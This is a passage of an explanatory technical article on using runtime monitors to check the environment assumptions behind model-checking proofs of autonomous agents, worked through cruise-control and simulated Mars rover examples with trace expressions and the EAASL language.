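# Runtime verification of the environment assumptions behind formal verification

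## What does a formal proof take for granted about a system's surroundings?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or an equivalent exhaustive automatic search, to establish that a system has a stated property. When the system is a self-driving car or a robot, the proof has to include a description of the road, the driver or the terrain as well as the software, and it holds only for surroundings that fit that description. Engineers cannot prove that the real world fits, but they can monitor it with runtime verification, a branch of formal methods in which a program compares the events of an actual run with a formal specification. If that specification is the same description of the surroundings used in the proof, the program can raise an alarm when something happens that the proof did not cover.

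### Model checking

Much of the work on this idea starts from model checking. *Introduction* (Katoen, 2007), the first lecture of a course on the subject, defines it as an automated technique that takes a finite-state model of a system and a formal property, and systematically checks whether the property holds in the model. A state is a snapshot of everything the model tracks, such as the values of all its variables. A transition is a step from one state to a possible next one. The property is usually temporal, meaning that it concerns a whole run ("x never exceeds 200", "every request eventually gets an answer"), and engineers write it in a temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". The model checker searches every state that the model can reach. If the property fails, it outputs a counterexample, a step-by-step path to the failure.

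In Katoen's small example, three processes share a variable x, which starts at 0. One process adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and a third resets x to 0 whenever it equals 200. The model checker Spin finds a run in which x falls below 0, even though every process tests x before changing it. When x is 200, the subtracting process checks that x is above 0. The third process then resets x to 0 before the subtraction happens, so the subtraction makes x −1. A tester could run the program for a long time without hitting this order of steps. Combining the test and the subtraction into one indivisible step fixes the error.

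Nothing outside those three processes can change x, so the model checker has a complete list of causes. It has no such list for a program that reads sensors. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses as its running example a cruise control with four true-or-false inputs: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Each input depends on traffic, the road or the driver, which have no source code for the model checker to analyse. The model checker still needs a value for every input each time the program would query its sensors, so it tries all sixteen combinations, and each one opens a new branch of the search.

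Those inputs come from the environment model, the formal description of everything outside the verified system that can affect it. Even the sixteen-way version is a model, because someone chose the four statements and decided that nothing else about the road could affect the program. Ferrando and colleagues' model checker runs the decision-making program's actual code, so the environment is the part the engineers had to invent.

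Engineers often narrow the environment model further by leaving out combinations that they do not expect to occur (a structured abstraction). One reason is that a very permissive model can produce false alarms during the proof, which are counterexamples that could never occur in service. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) describes environment assumptions as what is expected of a component's operational environment, often stated as conditions on the component's inputs. It adds that software projects rarely document these assumptions fully and that finding them by hand is slow.

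### Runtime verification

*A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider et al., 2018) divides runtime verification into two main activities: creating a monitor from a specification and using it to evaluate traces. An event is any occurrence the instrumentation can record, such as a new belief the program forms about the road or a command to the brakes. A trace is the sequence of events from one execution. The monitor is a program that reads the trace event by event, either live or from a log, and tracks what the specification still allows. It reports a verdict of satisfied, violated or not yet decided.

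*Safety and Liveness Properties* (Katoen, 2019) gives the example of a cash machine where nobody can withdraw money before entering a correct PIN. A monitor for this rule only needs to record whether a correct PIN has been entered. If a withdrawal comes first, the verdict is "violated", and no later event can change it. Katoen calls such an opening stretch of a run a bad prefix, and a safety property is one whose every violation has a bad prefix. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a waiting process getting its turn. No finite trace can refute this, because the turn might still come, so the verdict stays undecided.

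A model checker covers all runs of a model, while a monitor covers a single run of the real system. Sánchez and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between applicability and completeness, because monitoring works on systems too large or too opaque to check statically but misses every trace that did not happen, and typically covers only the beginning of the one that did. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) concludes that monitoring gives weaker overall guarantees, and notes that the properties it can verify are a strict subset of those that model checking can. Katoen's 2007 lecture warns, however, that model checking verifies models and not realisations, and that any such verification is "only as good as the model of the system".

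### When a proof carries over

For properties of runs, we can use traces to say exactly when a result about the model also holds for the world. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) lists the basic statements that are true at each state of a run, such as "safe" or "at the speed limit", and calls the resulting sequence of sets a trace. This is the same as the monitor's notion of a trace if we count each set as one event. A property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it when all the system's traces are in that set.

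Katoen's 2019 lecture gives the theorem. Take two systems, here labelled Real and Model. Then

Traces(Real) ⊆ Traces(Model)

if and only if every property of this kind that holds for Model also holds for Real. The proof is short. Suppose the inclusion holds. If all of Model's traces are acceptable, then Real's traces, being among them, are acceptable too. For the converse, note that the set of Model's own traces counts as a property, which Model satisfies trivially. If every property carries over, this one does, and so Real has no trace outside the set.

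A model that meets the condition is an over-approximation: it allows at least every behaviour of the real thing. It may allow many more, which can lead to spurious failures. For the cruise control, Real is the program together with the actual road and driver. If the car runs the same program that was model checked, and the road and driver give it only input sequences that the environment model allows, then the search has already covered everything that the program and its surroundings can do together.

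A monitor sees only finite traces, so the finite version of the theorem is more useful here. Every finite trace of Real is a finite trace of Model exactly when every safety property of Model also holds for Real. A single observed trace that the model excludes refutes this condition, but no number of conforming traces can establish it. The refutation shows that some safety property of Model fails for Real, though not necessarily the one that the engineers proved. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driver who brakes and accelerates at the same time. The model may exclude this behaviour, but the car may still not crash.

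Traces do not capture everything that a proof can rest on. A guarantee about a trained component, for instance, may depend on the data that went into the training. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a more general form of the condition for cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical processes. They describe a situation by four things:

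- w, a real system, from the set W of possible real systems;
- e, the conditions it meets in operation, from a set E: road curvature, lighting, weather, network delay, human behaviour;
- m, the model from design time, from a set M;
- x, the offline material that went into design or verification, from a set X: training data, calibration logs, pre-trained networks.

Together they make up a configuration u = (w, e, m, x). An abstract guarantee Ĝ is true or false of the pair (m, x), and a theorem prover or model checker can settle it without any physical system in sight. An operational guarantee G is a falsifiable statement about the pair (w, e), the deployed system in its actual conditions. An assumption A is a statement about the whole configuration u, and it has to be one that could turn out true and could turn out false. With ⊨ for "satisfies", ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "implies", the condition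 is:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

If the model and its data satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds for this pairing of model and world, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee. Trace inclusion is one possible assumption. Li and colleagues give the example of "no distribution shift", which means that what the system observes in operation follows the same statistical distribution as the dataset engineers used to train and calibrate the model. This assumption involves all four components.

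The formula works only if A includes every assumption the proof needs. Li and colleagues introduce a single assumption as a necessary condition, which does not guarantee G on its own. An engineer who has checked nine of ten assumptions cannot yet infer G from Ĝ. If A is false, the system may still satisfy G, but the proof no longer gives a reason to think so.

### What published proofs assume

To find out how much of A researchers write down, Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024. Of these, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which deals with checking and recovery during operation. They used grounded theory, a qualitative method in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of setting them in advance. On a first pass, they marked each guarantee, its explicit and implicit assumptions, and anything the paper said about the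 consequences of a violation, using phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to" as cues. They excluded conditions too vague to be violated, such as an environment that "behaves reasonably", which left 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They then gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags and each guarantee one or more of 9, and sorted the assumption tags into four categories. Because one assumption can have several tags, the shares below are of 637 tags.

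| Category | What the assumptions concern | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | the chosen abstraction, the model's fidelity, neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | environment and other agents, human behaviour, faults, fixed tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | dynamics, actuator limits, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | sensing, perception | 8.5% |

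Two tags, properties of the chosen abstraction (35.5%) and the fidelity of the model to the physical system (14.3%), account for almost half of the total. Subtracting them from the modelling category leaves 4.0% for the two neural-network tags combined. The tag for the environment and other agents accounts for 7.1%, or about 45 of the 637, and human behaviour and faults together account for 1.9%. The last figure is low partly because the survey excluded research on human interaction and on security.

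Safety is the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags. Assumptions about perception take a smaller share under safety than under feasibility (a valid plan exists) or performance, even though failing to detect an obstacle is an obvious way for a car to violate a safety guarantee. Assumptions about sensing are similarly scarce under safety. Li and colleagues single out one exception, a 2021 paper by Yang and Ozay on controllers that lose measurements. Its safety proof assumes an explicit limit on the number of missing measurements in any window of a given length, which a monitor can check by counting.

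Most of the other assumptions are in a form less convenient for monitoring. Li and colleagues tried to formalise every assumption and recorded which elements of logic or mathematics each one needed. Temporal logics made up 3.0% of the 2,299 elements and state machines 0.6%; algebra, Boolean logic and references to system components were far more common. A fixed bound on a sensor value is easy enough to monitor. Assumptions about the order of events in the environment are well suited to a monitor that reads events one by one, but the literature seldom states them explicitly.

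These counts come from hand-coding what papers state, and Li and colleagues acknowledge their limitations. The abstraction tag is broad and may include some assumptions about sensing or perception. A page limit can also keep an assumption out of a paper even when the deployed system's engineers know about it. Still, nobody can generate a monitor for an assumption that hasn't been written down.

### The question for the monitor

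A monitor usually checks whether a system meets its requirements, such as whether a cash machine asks for the PIN. It can also check whether the system's surroundings match the assumptions behind a proof. An early example, *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016), modelled both an autonomous system and its environment as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and added a monitor to check during operation whether the design-time assumptions still held. In its evaluation, this combination secured the safety property in a larger part of the environment than the assumptions covered. Ferrando and colleagues later generated the monitor from the same environment model that the model checker had used, so an event the monitor cannot accept means that the abstraction behind the proof was wrong.

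Katoen's 2007 lecture uses an old distinction between verification, which is checking "that we are building the thing right", and validation, which is checking "that we are building the right thing". By the time the monitor starts, the model checker has already checked whether the system is correct in the model. The monitor then uses each new event to check whether the engineers built the right model.

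## How do assumptions about the environment make verification feasible, and what do they risk?

The more inputs an environment model allows, the longer the model checker has to search. Engineers can shorten the search by assuming that some inputs never occur, but the proof then doesn't cover those inputs. Ferrando and colleagues' cruise control example is small enough that both effects can be counted.

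### The cruise-control agent

The program is a belief-desire-intention agent, whose code works on three explicit kinds of data. Beliefs are statements the program stores as true, desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively working on. The programmer supplies plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the beliefs and a list of steps. The cruise control starts with the goal of being at the speed limit. One plan makes the car accelerate if it is safe, the driver is pressing neither pedal, and the car is not already accelerating or at the limit. Another makes the car brake when the belief that it is safe disappears, unless the driver is already braking.

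The agent's plans don't mention distances or speeds. A separate component, the abstraction engine, turns continuous sensor data into true-or-false statements, which it adds to or removes from the agent's beliefs. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) tested an earlier version of the agent in a simulation that calculated "safe" with a formula and passed the agent only the true-or-false result. The formula uses the positions and speeds of two cars, their braking limits and the reaction time, and it is true if the car behind can stop in time even when the one in front brakes as hard as possible.

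The agent receives four such statements from outside: `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_brakes` and `driver_accelerates`. For model checking, a small Java class replaces the car, the road and the abstraction engine. Whenever the agent performs an action or sleeps, the class picks at random which of the four statements are true. The model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), branches at each random choice and follows every outcome.

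### Counting the inputs

The unstructured abstraction allows any combination of inputs, so each choice has 2⁴ = 16 outcomes. Every further true-or-false input doubles the number, so eight inputs give 256 combinations and twenty give more than a million. The model checker also has to combine the inputs with every state the agent might be in, including its other beliefs and half-finished plans. Computer scientists call this growth state-space explosion.

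For a structured abstraction, Ferrando and colleagues assumed in 2018 that the driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time. This removes the four of the sixteen sets that contain both `driver_brakes` and `driver_accelerates`. They also assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. Four of the original sets contain `driver_accelerates` without `safe`, but the first assumption already removes two of them, so ten sets remain.

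The reduction compounds over a run. Ten successive choices allow 16¹⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) input sequences in the unstructured model and 10¹⁰ (ten billion) in the structured one, so the structured model covers less than 1% of the ten-step sequences. The number of states falls by much less, because many sequences bring the agent to the same state and the model checker only needs to explore each state once.

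### What the assumptions saved

Ferrando and colleagues checked the same property of the cruise control in 2018 and 2021. It requires that once the car has believed it is safe, it must keep returning to a point where it believes either that it is safe or that it is braking, so it can't remain in an unsafe situation forever without braking. The property applies only after the car has believed it is safe because the agent brakes only when it loses that belief. A car that had never held the belief would have nothing to trigger braking. The property sets no deadline for braking and concerns what the agent believes, so it does not by itself rule out a collision.

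| Experiment | Environment model | States | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 2018 | unstructured, written by hand | 4,906 | 32:17 |
| Cruise control, 2018 | unstructured, generated | 4,906 | 30:37 |
| Cruise control, 2018 | structured | 1,677 | 8:22 |
| Cruise control, 2021 | unstructured | 7,378 | 12:07 |
| Cruise control, 2021 | structured | 2,947 | 4:33 |
| Simulated Mars rover, 2021 | unstructured | out of memory | not completed |
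| Simulated Mars rover, 2021 | structured | 10,438 | 0:51 |

In the 2018 experiment, the assumptions cut the number of states by 66% and the time by 73%. The two unstructured models give some idea of how much the times vary for other reasons. One was hand-written Java and the other was generated automatically from a formal specification. Their searches visited the same number of states but differed in time by 1 minute 40 seconds, which is small compared with the 22 minutes that the assumptions saved.

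In the 2021 experiment, Ferrando and colleagues kept the rule that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, but dropped the ban on pressing both pedals. They added a rule that the driver must accelerate at some point before the car reaches the speed limit. The safety rule alone leaves twelve input sets. Until the driver first accelerates, the new rule also removes every set containing `at_speed_limit`, which leaves six. They describe the result as one third of the time and states, but their figures come to about 38% of the time and 40% of the states.

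Verification times are useful for comparing two environment models for the same agent and property, but not for comparing different experiments. The larger unstructured search of 2021 took less than half as long as the smaller one of 2018, and the rover check covered about 200 states a second, against about 11 for the structured cruise control on the same computer. Dennis and colleagues had noticed the same thing in their own results, and explained that producing a new state takes longer when the agent has a lot of logical reasoning to do.

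Verification of the rover produced a result only with assumptions about its environment. The agent steers a simulation of NASA's Curiosity around four waypoints and moves its mast and arm. It receives eight statements from outside: one on whether a movement is complete, three on whether the wheels, mast and arm are ready, and four on whether the mast and arm are open or closed. Ferrando and colleagues wanted to show that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling the first waypoint with its mast open and its arm closed, it will eventually believe it is patrolling the second with its mast closed and its arm open. Without assumptions, AJPF had to allow all 256 combinations of the statements, and it ran out of memory and crashed.

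They then added nine constraints. Three state that the wheels, mast and arm each become ready before any movement is complete. Two state that neither the mast nor the arm can be both open and closed, and these two alone reduce the 256 sets to 144. The last four state that a command to open or close the mast or arm always succeeds. With these constraints, AJPF finished in under a minute and found that the property holds.

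### What the excluded inputs put at risk

The unstructured cruise-control model includes every combination of the driver's pedals, so it is automatically an over-approximation of the real world with respect to those inputs. A structured model is an over-approximation only if its assumptions are true. The model checker did not check what the agent would do for any of the input sets that those assumptions exclude.

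Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who presses both pedals. If the cruise control had a fault that made it crash in this situation, but the environment model never supplied `driver_brakes` and `driver_accelerates` together, the search would never reach the fault and the verification would succeed. The system would then crash when a real driver pressed both pedals. The fault is hypothetical. In the published code, the plan for responding to the accelerator requires that the driver is not braking, so the brake takes priority. But the structured check on its own would also have accepted a version without that condition.

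The effects of an excluded input can also outlast the input. Pressing both pedals might leave the agent with a combination of beliefs and unfinished plans that the search never reached. If the driver then releases one pedal, the input is again one of the ten permitted sets, but the agent may still be in an unverified state.

How much a broken assumption matters depends on whether the proof needed it. In both 2018 and 2021, the original cruise control also satisfied its property in the unstructured model. For that agent and property, the assumptions only saved time, and the result holds even if a driver breaks them. When checking the unstructured model is feasible, an engineer can therefore find out whether an assumption is necessary.

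A second version of the agent could be verified only with an assumption about the driver. The original agent overrode the driver by refusing to accelerate in unsafe conditions. Many people think an autonomous vehicle should not be able to do this, and Ferrando and colleagues removed the restriction. The property then failed in the unstructured model, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation can prevent the car from ever braking. It still held in the structured model, which assumes that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. The proof now depended entirely on that assumption, and in simulation a driver who accelerated when it was unsafe could crash the car.

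The rover is harder to judge because the unstructured check did not finish, so nobody knows which of the nine constraints the property depends on. Some constraints are more likely to hold than others. A mast can't be physically open and closed at once, although a faulty sensor might report that it is. The assumption that the mast always obeys a command is much less likely to hold, and Ferrando and colleagues point out that a technical fault could stop a real mast from opening.

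Engineers can also exclude more than they meant to. The 2021 speed-limit rule excludes any run in which the car reaches the limit before the driver has accelerated. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a car has to accelerate to reach the limit, which is reasonable for a car that starts below it. But `driver_accelerates` refers to acceleration by the driver, and a cruise control is meant to accelerate the car without the driver. Taken literally, the model excludes the case where the agent brings the car up to the speed limit by itself.

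The 2018 paper has a similar problem, because its formula for choosing input sets is stricter than the text around it. For each pair of statements that must not both be true, the formula requires exactly one to be true. This would leave four sets instead of ten, and the driver would always be pressing one pedal or the other. The text and the rest of the specification allow the driver to press neither, so ten fits the stated assumptions. But if the software followed the formula, part of the saving came from leaving out a driver with both feet off the pedals, which is how people normally use cruise control.

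### Working without a structured environment

Dennis and colleagues argue for the unstructured model. They aim to verify how the agent behaves whatever information it receives, without making any claim about how the real world works. They point out that detailed environment models contain assumptions buried in executable code, where end users and even the modellers may not notice them. A guarantee that the system will achieve something then has preconditions that are hard to extract.

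Dennis and colleagues instead check the agent against a very permissive environment and write any assumptions into the theorem. In one example, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. At each step the environment either reports a person or does not, and the model checker explores both options. It established that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To prove that the robot will find the person, they added the premises that the sensors are correct, that the motors are correct, and that the person stays in the same square. An automated theorem prover then derived the conclusion. Without the third premise the proof fails, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time. The theorem states this premise explicitly, so readers can see that it doesn't apply to a person who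 moves.

Permissive inputs can also expose errors that engineers would not think to test for. Dennis and colleagues applied the method to an agent that controls a satellite, after the team had tested the software in simulation and on laboratory hardware. Model checking found cases that the plans did not handle, such as a report of a newly broken thruster arriving after the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster being reported as broken again. The programmers added plans for these cases. Assuming that such timing never happens would have excluded them from the search.

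Dennis and colleagues also let the driver of their cruise control brake and accelerate at once. They say it is debatable whether this is an over-approximation, since a malfunctioning sensor could send contradictory information. Assumptions that sound like common sense therefore need care, because the agent receives only a report about the pedals, which can be wrong even when the driver is behaving normally.

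The main argument against the unstructured model is that verification with it is slow. Dennis and colleagues describe their verification technology as very slow and say that the number of possible inputs limits what it can handle. For the satellite, they proved that if planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster. With eight possible inputs, covering faults in all three thrusters, the check explored 16,609 states and took 1 hour 19 minutes. They also wanted to show that the satellite holds its position if every broken thruster can be repaired. Including the premises for all three thrusters made the theorem too large to process in a reasonable time, so they allowed only one thruster to break. With four inputs, this check explored 2,890 states and took just over 7 minutes.

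That restriction is also an assumption about the environment, even though the model checker still tried every combination of the four remaining inputs. Dennis and colleagues defend it by pointing out that they list the permitted inputs next to each result, so a reader can see what the check covered. They also simplify timing by assuming that reasoning takes no time and that inputs change only when the agent acts. Unless engineers can show that this simplification makes no difference, even an unstructured check leaves out cases where new information arrives while the agent is still processing the last report.

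So the unstructured model is the better choice when the check finishes and the property holds. Otherwise, engineers have to assume something about the environment, either in the theorem or in the model. Ferrando and colleagues put their assumptions in the model, but they write them as a short list of constraints separate from the agent's code. This partly answers the objection about hidden assumptions. They can also compare these constraints with the behaviour of a real driver.

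## How can one specification drive both the model checker and the monitor?

Ferrando and colleagues write their assumptions down once and derive two programs from them. One supplies inputs to the agent during model checking. The other is the monitor, which checks the inputs the agent receives from a real or simulated car against the same assumptions. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first short account of the method, and their two longer papers developed it on the cruise control and the rover.

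Both programs come from a trace expression, a formula that defines a set of allowed traces. In 2018, Ferrando and colleagues filled in a template for trace expressions by hand. Readers found the approach promising but too complex for people outside formal verification. In response, Ferrando and colleagues added a simpler language in 2021, along with a compiler that turns it into trace expressions.

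### Events and trace expressions

The monitor receives an event each time the abstraction engine asserts a belief (`+safe`) or removes one (`−safe`), and each time the agent performs an action (`accelerate`). The removal `−safe` happens at a single moment, but the absence of `safe` can last for minutes, so the monitor has to infer the absence from earlier events.

Trace expressions refer to sets of events, called event types, so that one formula can cover every action, for example. With θ for an event type and τ for a trace expression, the building blocks are:

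- **Empty trace**, ε: no events at all.
- **Prefix**, θ:τ. The first event belongs to θ, and the rest is a trace of τ.
- **Concatenation**, τ₁·τ₂. A trace of τ₁ comes first and a trace of τ₂ follows it.
- **Union**, τ₁∨τ₂: a trace of τ₁ or of τ₂.
- **Intersection**, τ₁∧τ₂: a trace that belongs to both.
- **Shuffle**, τ₁|τ₂. A trace of τ₁ and a trace of τ₂ mix in any way that keeps each one's own order.
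- **Filter**, θ≫τ. Delete every event outside θ, and what remains is a trace of τ.

An expression can also contain itself, so it can describe infinite runs. For example, S = (`+safe`:S) ∨ (`−safe`:S) allows `safe` to appear and disappear forever.

A monitor can execute such a formula because each event turns the current expression into a new one that describes what may happen next. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2016), in *Comparing Trace Expressions and Linear Temporal Logic for Runtime Verification*, give the rules, writing τ –e→ τ′ when event e turns τ into τ′:

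- θ:τ becomes τ if e belongs to θ. Otherwise it has no transition.
- A union can follow a transition of either side.
- An intersection needs a transition on both sides.
- In a shuffle, one side changes and the other stays as it was.
- In a concatenation, the first part changes. If the first part could already be finished, the second part may start instead.
- A filter applies the rules of τ to events in θ and stays unchanged for all others.

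If the rules produce no next expression, the trace expression does not allow the event, and the monitor reports a violation. The monitor doesn't need to store the trace, because the current expression contains everything about past events that is needed to check later ones.

### Three forms of constraint

In 2021, Ferrando and colleagues added EAASL (Environment Assumptions for Autonomous Systems Language). A specification names the agent, lists the beliefs the environment can supply and the actions the agent can perform, and then lists constraints, which take three forms. If there are no constraints, the result is the unstructured abstraction.

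A *when* constraint ties one belief to another for as long as the first one lasts:

`when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe`

The car has to believe `safe` from when `driver_accelerates` arrives until `driver_accelerates` is gone, not just at some earlier point.

A *before* constraint concerns only the order of first appearance:

`car believes driver_accelerates before believing at_speed_limit`

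Once the driver has accelerated, this constraint has no further effect, even if the driver released the pedal long before the car reached the limit.

A *cause* constraint links an action to its result. The example comes from the rover:

`the action control_mast(open) causes curiosity to believe mast(open)`

Variants of these forms use "does not believe" in place of "believes". The rule that the rover's mast can't be both open and closed is a *when* constraint of this kind. A *before* constraint can also start with an action, which would have avoided the problem with the speed-limit rule. As written, that rule excludes a car that the agent brings up to the limit by itself. In their 2018 abstract, Ferrando and colleagues wanted to say that a car can reach the speed limit only after "an acceleration has been performed". The constraint `car performs accelerate before believing at_speed_limit`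 expresses this and covers both the driver and the agent, because the agent's code performs `accelerate` in both cases.

EAASL has no way to state a deadline, a probability or a number of repetitions.

### From constraints to one expression

The compiler first builds an expression without constraints. Each belief gets a small formula like S above, which lets it come and go freely, and each action gets one that lets the agent perform it at any time. A shuffle combines them all. The compiler then intersects this with one expression for each constraint, inside a filter that passes only the events the constraint mentions. For the cruise control, the result is:

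(Beliefs | Actions) ∧ (θ₁≫Neither) ∧ (θ₂≫Waiting)

Here θ₁ contains the assertions and removals of `safe` and `driver_accelerates`, and θ₂ those of `driver_accelerates` and `at_speed_limit`.

*Neither* is the starting point of the *when* constraint, at which neither `safe` nor `driver_accelerates` is present. The constraint needs three equations because a trace expression deals in events and has to work out which beliefs are currently present. With descriptive names for the states, Ferrando and colleagues' equations are equivalent to:

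- Neither = (`+safe` : SafeOnly) ∨ (`−safe` : Neither) ∨ (`−driver_accelerates` : Neither)
- SafeOnly = (`+driver_accelerates` : Both) ∨ (`−safe` : Neither) ∨ (`+safe` : SafeOnly) ∨ (`−driver_accelerates` : SafeOnly)
- Both = (`−driver_accelerates` : SafeOnly) ∨ (`+safe` : Both) ∨ (`+driver_accelerates` : Both)

Several options lead back to the state they start from, to cover repeated messages such as a second `+safe` when `safe` is already present. The constraint is imposed entirely by leaving out two options. The Neither state has no option for `+driver_accelerates`, and the Both state has none for `−safe`.

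The *before* constraint needs only two states. In *Waiting*, it does not accept `+at_speed_limit`. The event `+driver_accelerates` moves it to *Free*, where it accepts every event that passes the filter from then on. A *cause* constraint also has two states. After `control_mast(open)`, it accepts only `+mast(open)`, so any further action before that event is a violation.

The compiler also has to know which beliefs are present at the start. If the car starts with `safe` already present but the expression starts at Neither, the monitor will wrongly reject a driver who accelerates. An engineer who attaches the monitor mid-drive faces the same problem.

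### The Java environment

For model checking, the translator fills in the Java method that supplies the agent's inputs. It begins with the *when* constraints. The translator considers every way of making each belief present or absent and keeps the combinations that satisfy the constraints. If B₁ is the event a constraint restricts and B₂ is the event it requires, then a set S has to satisfy

B₁ ∈ S ⇒ B₂ ∈ S

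If k sets of beliefs remain, the generated method picks a number from 1 to k, and the if-statement for that number passes the corresponding set to the agent. As before, AJPF explores every choice.

The other constraints add conditions to these if-statements. For the rover's mast, each set without `mast(open)` is available only if the last action was not `control_mast(open)`. For the speed-limit rule, the method has a variable that starts as false and becomes true when the method first supplies a set containing `driver_accelerates`. A set containing `at_speed_limit` is available only if the variable is already true. The method never has to remove a belief, because AJPF clears all the inputs before each call.

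This translator uses the known layout of the compiled expression to pick out the parts for beliefs, actions and constraints, and writes matching Java code for each. It doesn't execute the transition rules. A trace expression with a different layout would still work for monitoring but would need a new translator for model checking.

### The monitor, run by hand

The monitor works on the trace expression itself. Ferrando and colleagues represent the expression as a term in Prolog, a logic programming language, and a Prolog program applies the transition rules. The Java code that connects the agent to the car or simulator sends the monitor every assertion, removal and action.

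Suppose the cruise control starts with no beliefs from outside and accelerates on its own, and then the driver uses the accelerator twice. The part of the expression for beliefs and actions accepts every event in this trace and always returns to an equivalent form, so the table shows only the two constraints.

| Step | Event | *When* constraint | *Before* constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | Neither | Waiting |
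| 1 | `+safe` | SafeOnly | Waiting |
| 2 | action `accelerate` | SafeOnly | Waiting |
| 3 | `+driver_accelerates` | Both | Free |
| 4 | `−driver_accelerates` | SafeOnly | Free |
| 5 | `−safe` | Neither | Free |
| 6 | action `brake` | Neither | Free |
| 7 | `+driver_accelerates` | no transition | Free |

At step 1, `+safe` passes the first filter and turns Neither into SafeOnly. The second filter blocks it, so Waiting stays as it is. Both filters block the agent's two actions. At step 3, `+driver_accelerates` passes both filters and changes both constraints.

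The event arrives again at step 7, but this time `safe` is absent. The belief part of the expression and the part named `Free` both accept the event, but the part named `Neither` accepts only `+safe`, `−safe` and `−driver_accelerates`. An intersection accepts an event only if every part does, so the whole expression rejects this one and the monitor reports a violation. When Ferrando and colleagues provoked this violation in their simulator, the state in the monitor's error message had the same three options.

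Up to step 6, the verdict is "not yet decided". It can never become "satisfied", because the driver could always break the rule later. After step 7, the verdict is "violated", and the seven events are what Katoen calls a bad prefix.

The *when* constraint is stronger than it sounds. Suppose that after step 3 in the trace, the driver keeps a foot on the accelerator and the car in front brakes. The abstraction engine withdraws `safe`, but Both has no option for `−safe`, so the monitor reports a violation even though the driver has done nothing new. To satisfy "the driver accelerates only when it is safe", drivers must release the pedal before the situation becomes unsafe. The report is correct, since the model checker never supplied `driver_accelerates` without `safe`, but it might surprise an engineer who was thinking only of drivers pressing the pedal at the wrong moment.

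When the system stops, the monitor also checks that the current expression allows the empty trace, and it reports an error if the expression does not. The cruise-control expression describes only endless runs, so this rule, taken literally, would produce an error whenever someone switched the system off.

### Why not temporal logic?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for properties in model checking, and AJPF itself uses an extended form of it. LTL formulas can refer directly to the beliefs present at each moment, so the *when* constraint fits on one line, with □ for "always":

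□(`driver_accelerates` → `safe`)

In 2018, Ferrando and colleagues said they chose trace expressions for their expressive power. In 2021, they added the practical reasons that they already knew the formalism well and that it came with tools that generate monitors without any extra code.

Their example of the extra power is a rover that collects soil samples during a mission and must leave all of them at the base at the end. If it collects n samples, it must then perform exactly n leaving actions, and n isn't fixed in advance. LTL can't express this rule because a monitor for an LTL formula needs only a fixed number of states, so if the rover can collect enough samples, two different counts must lead to the same state. From then on, the monitor behaves the same whether the rover still has, say, five samples to leave or eight.

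A trace expression can count by growing. Adapting a formula from Ancona and colleagues, the rule is:

M = ε ∨ (`collect` : (M · (`leave` : ε)))

Each `collect` adds one `leave` to the end of the current expression, which is M·(`leave`:ε) after one sample and M·(`leave`:ε)·(`leave`:ε) after two. The first `leave` event uses up one of them and removes M, so the rover can't go back to collecting.

LTL can express some properties of infinite traces that trace expressions can't. For example, an LTL formula can require that the driver eventually releases the accelerator, which excludes the infinite run in which this never happens. A trace expression can't exclude that run while still allowing the driver to wait for any finite time. This difference doesn't affect monitoring, because a monitor observes only finite traces. Ancona and colleagues therefore compare the two formalisms by their verdicts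 on finite traces, and prove that every LTL formula has a trace expression with the same verdicts. The converse fails because trace expressions can count.

The counting makes the current expression grow with the number of samples, whereas the expressions compiled from EAASL never exceed a fixed size. A complicated intersection can also delay the alarm. Ancona and colleagues give an expression for traces with equal numbers of a, b and c, in that order. Its monitor accepts the sequence a, a, b, c, although the c has come too early for any continuation to be correct, and reports the error only at the next event. Their second expression for the same traces rejects the c immediately.

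A model checker can't use a counting rule directly, so Ferrando and colleagues propose giving it an over-approximation while the monitor enforces the exact rule. For the rover, the over-approximation might allow any number of `collect` actions followed by any number of `leave` actions.

None of this power was necessary for the cruise control or the rover. EAASL can't express the rule about samples, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that its compiler could have targeted most of the temporal logics they survey. They chose trace expressions partly so that they could extend EAASL later without replacing the layers beneath it.

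### Do the two translations agree?

Sharing a source does not guarantee that the Java environment and the monitor describe the same surroundings. Let Accepted be the input sequences that the monitor allows and Generated those that the Java environment can supply. For the proof to cover every run without an alarm, we need

Accepted ⊆ Generated

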